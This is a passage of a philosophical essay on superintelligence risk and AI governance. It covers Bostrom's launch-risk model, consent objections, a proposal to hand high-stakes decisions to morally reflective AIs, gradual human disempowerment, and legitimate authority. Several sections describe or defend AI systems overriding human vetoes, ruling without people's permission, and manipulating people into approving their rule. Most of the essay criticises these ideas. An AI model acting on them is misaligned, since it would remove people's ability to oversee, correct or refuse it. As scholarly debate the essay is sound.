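### How bad people think extinction would be

The commenter also cited 2019 experiments by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, who adapted a question of Parfit's about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Participants generally ranked the outcomes in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

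Someone who cares greatly about future generations should usually choose the second difference, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Most participants chose the first. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people don't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This fits the claim that people care mainly about those now alive, since the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second.

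But participants also thought that humanity should try to prevent extinction. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, or described people becoming unable to have children instead of being killed. Most did when told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future.

Both sides can use these results because the results concern different questions. The plain version measures what people think when nobody mentions the future, and the prompted versions come closer to an informed judgement. The version with a very good future is the most relevant to superintelligence, because supporters of superintelligence hope for such a future. But a researcher who describes a wonderful future may steer participants' answers, and a preference that appears only after prompting may be too weak to affect what they would choose.

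None of the participants had to give anything up. A person can judge that extinction is uniquely bad and still prefer a 10% risk of it to the certainty of losing her parents. To compare the welfare and preference versions properly, researchers would have to offer people trade-offs between longer lives for existing people and the survival of humanity.

### A certain death toll of 97%

Another objection came from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk could be defined more generally as the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. The simplest model therefore gives the same score, 42 expected years per person, to two very different launches. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years.

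The commenter who noticed this thought that people would overwhelmingly find the certain toll morally reprehensible. He then argued that the shared risk is worse, because survivors of the certain toll could have children and rebuild, but if people die from the shared risk, there will probably be no survivors. He concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain toll, and that if the certain toll is unacceptable, the shared risk must be too.

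Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a chosen part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. The second difference he suggested is that the certain toll leaves some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes and not only of chances.

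The commenter had tried to remove some of these differences by choosing the survivors at random, in large groups of families and friends. Everyone would have the same chance of surviving, and nobody would survive alone, but the outcomes would still be unequal. That inequality may be what makes the certain toll so repugnant, since most people die so that a few can benefit, whereas in a shared disaster nobody benefits from anyone else's death. Someone can therefore reject the certain toll as unjust and still accept some shared risks, even if she thinks their expected outcome is worse.

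Bostrom's other distinction is less convincing. Developers who launch a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone are taking an action, and "allowing progress" understates what they do.

Nobody seems to have surveyed people about the two launches, but the prediction that most would reject the one with the certain toll is very plausible. If they would, their approval depends on more than expected life-years. This wouldn't be evidence that the model miscalculates expected life-years, because people who object to a launch as unjust aren't estimating how long anyone would live.

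### Häggström on consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says Bostrom greatly influenced his views about AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom restricts nearly all of his analysis to people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, and the analysis does not account for that concern.

He thinks the average person would reject the bargain outright. If someone asked her what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects she would ask what the questioner had been smoking rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this. Such a refusal might also express disbelief in the offer, as it did for some people who turned down the experience machine.

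Häggström anticipates the defence that people are confused about their preferences and would agree with Bostrom's model if they thought clearly. He calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes the kind that gives people much longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. However, in Bostrom's undiscounted model, launching immediately at a 95% risk is best only if waiting would never make a launch safer. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 15 years. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, never launching would be best.

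Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, because that requirement would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and Häggström calls Bostrom's similar disclaimer about future generations a "deniability clause". Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, since a policymaker might act on it.

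The disclaimer is logically correct. A person could accept every number in the paper and still disapprove of a launch because she thinks nobody has the right to take a 19% risk with everyone's lives, however many years people might gain. Many of the Americans who told pollsters that developers should wait for proof of safety may hold something like this standard. The calculation can't refute that standard or justify developers in ignoring it.

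The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk. Majority consent wouldn't solve this. If most voters had 10 years left, they could approve a 50% risk that, by the formula with a 3% discount rate, was in their own interests but against those of people with 70 years left. Many of those people would be children, who couldn't vote.

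## A proposal to hand high-stakes decisions to AI

If developers launch a superintelligence and it works, someone still has to decide what to do with it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He also argues that the AIs should reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result, instead of preserving roughly what people value now. He thinks a reader could accept either claim without the other.

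He wants people to check six things before the handover:

1. There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
2. They are good at philosophy and want to find the moral truth, even where it differs from what people believe.
3. They stay willing to revise their values and don't lock in the ones they happen to have.
4. Their preferences are consistent and change only for good reasons, which he thinks isn't yet true of any AI.
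5. They are far more intelligent than people.
6. They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then spent some time advising people on high-stakes decisions.

All six are about the AIs, and none requires the agreement of the people the AIs would govern. He expects people to cooperate, perhaps by giving AIs political rights, with the AIs then becoming so numerous that they make nearly every decision. Or rival groups might agree to let AIs decide because each group expects the AIs to take its side. But he treats approval as one way to bring about the handover, not as a test of whether it would be good.

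### The case from better decisions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster. Evolution didn't select people for goodness, whereas developers can aim for it directly. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to be president.

This argument could persuade someone who cares only about human welfare, since a government that prevents wars and pandemics is good for almost everyone. But no human would experience most of the value he hopes to gain. He compares three futures. In the best, someone organises the universe according to the correct moral theory. In the next best, they follow a compromise among reasonable theories. In the worst, which he expects if people stay in charge, nobody directs the universe towards any moral aim. He guesses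 that the compromise is less than a tenth as valuable as the best future, and that the undirected future is less than a tenth as valuable as the compromise. On those guesses, keeping people in charge would lose more than 99% of the possible value.

Much of that value would lie in the lives of digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences. He thinks they could vastly outnumber humans, and that people who ignore the suffering of wild animals would probably neglect digital minds too.

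He concedes that people might not like the results. An AI might conclude that the best world is the one in Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. He expects that people in charge would refuse to create that world even if they learned that they ought to, and he gives this as a reason not to leave them in charge.

### What the replies appeal to

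Some of his replies to objections rely on a standard of welfare, some on what people would want on reflection, and many on impartial value, which counts everyone's good equally.

| Worry | Reply | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| People would lose their say | Without a handover, far more digital minds would have no say | Impartial value and equal rights |
| People would lose their say | People could keep the solar system while AIs decide about the rest of space | What people want now |
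| People would lose their say | What may matter is how good decisions are, not who makes them | Impartial value |
| People would lose their say | Billions of beings could benefit for every human who loses a vote | Welfare, added up impartially |
| People would dislike the result | The future would probably be bad without a handover | Mainly impartial value |
| People would dislike the result | Human values will drift anyway unless someone freezes them | What people want now |
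| People would dislike the result | People have reason to do what they would want if they reflected more | Reflection |
| People would dislike the result | If some things are objectively valuable, people ought to care about them | Impartial value |
| People would dislike the result | If nothing is, AIs can follow a compromise among the values people would reach on reflection | Reflection |

Only one reply is mainly about welfare, nearly all of it the welfare of digital minds. The replies give a person who would lose her vote little reason to think she would be better off, apart from the general benefits of good government.

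He can reasonably tell a utilitarian that a handover would do the most good, and tell everyone else that they would get what they want too. But both replies have to support the same arrangement, and they don't. People who keep the solar system haven't handed over the government of anywhere they live. They could go on farming animals and making slow decisions about dangerous technology, although the argument that AI would make better decisions was an argument for stopping them. He concedes in a footnote that the compromise would allow serious moral errors nearby, but still thinks it is worthwhile. The compromise also conflicts with giving digital minds the vote, because if enough of them live in the solar system, people won't keep control of it.

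The reply about reflection changes standards partway through. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone about to drink a liquid without knowing it is poisoned. She already wants to live, so, like Railton's Lonnie, she lacks only a fact. He then says that moral truths, if there are any, describe something like what our idealised selves would care about, so we have reason to follow them. But someone could know every fact about digital minds and still care more about her grandchildren than about a trillion strangers. He can be sure that her idealised self would side with the AI only if he assumes from the start that this self is impartial. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, can say she is mistaken. That may be so, but it is a claim about morality and doesn't predict what she would approve of.

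The same problem affects his argument against a human veto. He compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Both players want to win, so the beginner's vetoes will nearly always be mistakes by the beginner's own standards. The comparison works for stopping an epidemic, where people and the AI have the same aim. It fails where people understand the AI's plan and want something else. He says that an AI's most radical recommendations are especially likely to go against human preferences.

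### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call an institution aligned to the extent that it satisfies human wants, leaving aside whether it is just. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. They add that states also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them fed and educated.

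If AI can do all that work more cheaply, governments will no longer have this reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Firms and countries that keep humans in charge may lose to competitors that don't, even if nobody plots a takeover and every AI does exactly what its owner asks. The argument assumes that AI keeps improving, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds in gradual scenarios generally.

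Life might look good for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are rich, crime is low and public services work well, but elections change very little. They think this would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life were lower than today, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose. A hedonist might see little loss. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, which is bad on any theory of welfare.

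Their definition of alignment has a weakness too. If AI-made culture taught people to want whatever the system provided, the system would satisfy human wants and count as aligned. They acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences, and answer that one can still study how culture affects human welfare. That answer is reasonable, but it makes welfare the standard instead of preferences.

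Bentham's Bulldog also fears a future run by profit-maximising AIs, but thinks a handover to virtuous ones would be different. The two sides disagree about what would keep AIs good afterwards. He relies on their character, and suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for people to take power back. But a government that can predict and prevent any protest could ignore that process, so it would work only while the AIs allowed it. Approval matters in practice because a government that loses power when people turn against it has to notice that they are unhappy, even when it has sincerely misjudged what is good for them.

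David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, defended it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why it would be bad for humans to lose control if AIs then did something more valuable with the universe. Duvenaud replied that people who keep control can create that future themselves if they decide it would be wonderful, so there is no need to leave it to chance. He expects unguided competition to favour beings that want growth for its own sake. This is a strong argument against losing control by accident, but a weaker one against a planned handover, because Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would not choose the best future even if they knew what it was.

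Duvenaud also rejects the argument that locking in our values would be a mistake because locking in those of a thousand years ago would have been. If we measure progress by closeness to our own values, the world will seem to improve steadily until today and get worse afterwards. Wiblin objected that a moral realist would measure progress by closeness to the truth, as in science. Duvenaud agreed, but doubted that competing AIs would care about the truth either.

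Yet Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that in a good future people probably will have handed most decisions over. His condition is that people would, on reflection, say "Two thumbs up" if the AI asked whether they agreed with how it was running things. So he and Bentham's Bulldog disagree less about whether AI should make the decisions than about what makes the decisions good. An AI that created the world of the repugnant conclusion could pass Bentham's Bulldog's test even without the approval that Duvenaud requires.

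### Wanting human descendants

Duvenaud said that when he first imagined some other race running the Earth in a thousand years, he didn't mind. Then he thought of his children having children, and wondered on which day someone would kill or replace them.

In her post *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery argues from this kind of feeling against the view that people should welcome superior AIs as their replacements. She accepts that it would be hard to justify a theory of moral value that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She would accept very gradual change if each generation produced and endorsed the next.

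One reader replied that he also has an inborn preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to set it aside. He is right that a preference isn't reasonable just because it is inborn. But few people would tell a mother to stop preferring her own child because a stranger's child is more talented. She isn't claiming that her child matters more from an impartial point of view, so we can't use an impartial tally to show that she is mistaken. Someone can prefer human descendants in the same way. Both preferences have limits. A mother may feed her own child first but may not enslave her neighbour's, and a person who hopes that humans will inherit the Earth must still treat any digital minds decently.

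Bentham's Bulldog isn't proposing to replace anyone, so a supporter of his handover could share Panickssery's preference. The handover and the preference would conflict if the AIs decided that other beings could make better use of the space and energy that people need. A reader of her post suggested a division much like his, in which ordinary human values would govern everything within a billion light years and impartial values would govern the rest. Another reader answered that people today don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

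Whether humans still exist in a thousand years will hardly affect how well Panickssery's life goes, at least on a hedonistic theory or on Parfit's Success Theory. Her preference about their survival is therefore almost no evidence about her welfare, but it can still be a reason to include her in the decision.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Suppose that AIs would make better decisions. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that being better at making decisions doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he would ask such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a dietitian may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't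 give her the right to decide what he eats.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation may be valuable only because of its results. He points out that nobody thinks scientists have to consult the public before developing a cancer treatment. That is true, but a doctor still has to ask a patient before giving her the treatment. He also compares a handover to electing representatives. But representatives have authority because voters choose them and can dismiss them, not because they are wise.

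Giving digital minds the vote would avoid Estlund's objection, because they would govern as fellow citizens and wouldn't have to claim to know best. If they have interests of their own, there is a serious case for it. But a digital mind with interests would deserve a vote whether or not it was good at philosophy, so the reflective AIs wouldn't necessarily end up in charge. Giving digital minds the vote would also favour whoever could afford to run the most copies.

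Estlund thinks authority doesn't always require actual consent. He describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses to accept her authority, but Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong, and that she therefore has authority over him anyway. A defender of the handover could say that people who refuse to let AI prevent a catastrophe are like this passenger. That might justify letting an AI give orders during an emergency. Permanent rule is much harder to justify, because Estlund also holds that the case for someone's authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. For example, if the AIs endorsed the repugnant conclusion, many philosophers would take that as proof that the AIs were bad at philosophy.

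### What people would have agreed to

Someone who says that people would, on reflection, accept AI rule offers hypothetical consent in place of actual consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

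Dworkin would have sold the painting only because he didn't know its value, whereas supporters of AI rule appeal to what people would say if they knew more. This kind of hypothetical agreement is better evidence that the arrangement is good, but people still haven't agreed to it.

Hypothetical consent has force when the person can't be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would probably want her to. If he is awake and refuses, his refusal counts even if she is right that he would change his mind after a year's thought. Someone planning for people not yet born has to guess what those people would want, but can ask the people alive now.

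Actual consent is a demanding standard, and hardly anyone has ever consented to their government. Most people are born under one, and many voted against the party in power. But an election gives the losers an equal vote and another chance in a few years. A referendum on handing high-stakes decisions to AI could also give the losers an equal vote, but they would have another chance only if people could really reverse the decision.

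### Whether a life can improve without endorsement

Estlund's argument leaves open that a benevolent AI government might wrong the people who reject it and still be good for them. Dworkin's later work casts doubt on whether it could be good for them. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argued that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it as valuable. Being loved by many people does little to improve a misanthrope's life if he thinks their love is worthless. Dworkin used this claim to argue against paternalism. If a government forces someone to pray and she sees no value in it, praying doesn't make her life better.

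The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson rejected this claim in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003). If he is right, some things improve a person's life whether or not she endorses them. A man who despises vaccines but is healthy because his parents had him vaccinated is surely better off for it. Dworkin could answer that the man still endorses being healthy. A brilliant painter who dies convinced that her work was worthless is a harder case for Dworkin, since she rejects the achievement that seems to have made her life better. But forced prayer is a hard case for Dworkin's critics. Some goods, such as relief from pain, probably don't depend on endorsement, while others, such as religious devotion, probably do.

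### A good government that people reject

Ana disapproves of the AI-run future even though it would cure her illness. Suppose that future arrives and the AI governs well, but she never accepts it. Estlund's argument implies that the AI's good decisions don't by themselves give it authority over her. But she may well be better off, even on Dworkin's view, because his claim applies separately to each part of her life. She values being free of pain, so the cure improves her life even though she rejects the government that provided it.

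The AI might find work for her that suits her talents perfectly, or relieve her of the burden of politics. If she sees no value in these things, Dworkin has to say that they don't benefit her, whereas someone who agrees with Wilkinson can count them as benefits. She has also lost a share in governing, which she did value.

Her case would be different if nearly everyone felt as she does, because the AI would then have to enforce its decisions on a hostile population. The surveillance and punishment this required could offset much of the good it did.

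### A government that people learn to accept

Suppose that most people reject the AI government at first. It runs the schools, writes the news and advises everyone for forty years, and by the end nearly everybody approves of it. Its defenders no longer have to rely on hypothetical consent, because people actually accept it. They would also give it Duvenaud's two thumbs up.

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. But an AI that only taught and advised might not be coercing anyone, and every government teaches children to think well of it to some extent. The acceptance would count for more if people had heard the best arguments against the AI from sources it didn't control, and could have voted it out. Even then, the AI would still have started ruling without permission, though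 people could forgive it for that.

As for welfare, Dworkin thought that a person's life can improve if she comes to endorse something that others pushed her into, but not if their methods damaged her ability to judge it critically. On this view, the AI's benefits would count as improvements to people's lives if it won them over with honest arguments. If it used the methods of Huxley's rulers, their endorsement wouldn't count, and they would be no better off than people who had never accepted the AI.

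Oddly, this implies that two women could live equally healthy and happy lives under the same government, yet one could be better off only because of how she came to approve of it. Someone who sides with Wilkinson can say instead that health and friendship were good for both women all along. On that view, the AI wronged the woman it manipulated and may have harmed her by leaving her with a false picture of her situation, but the manipulation didn't cancel the good the AI had done her.
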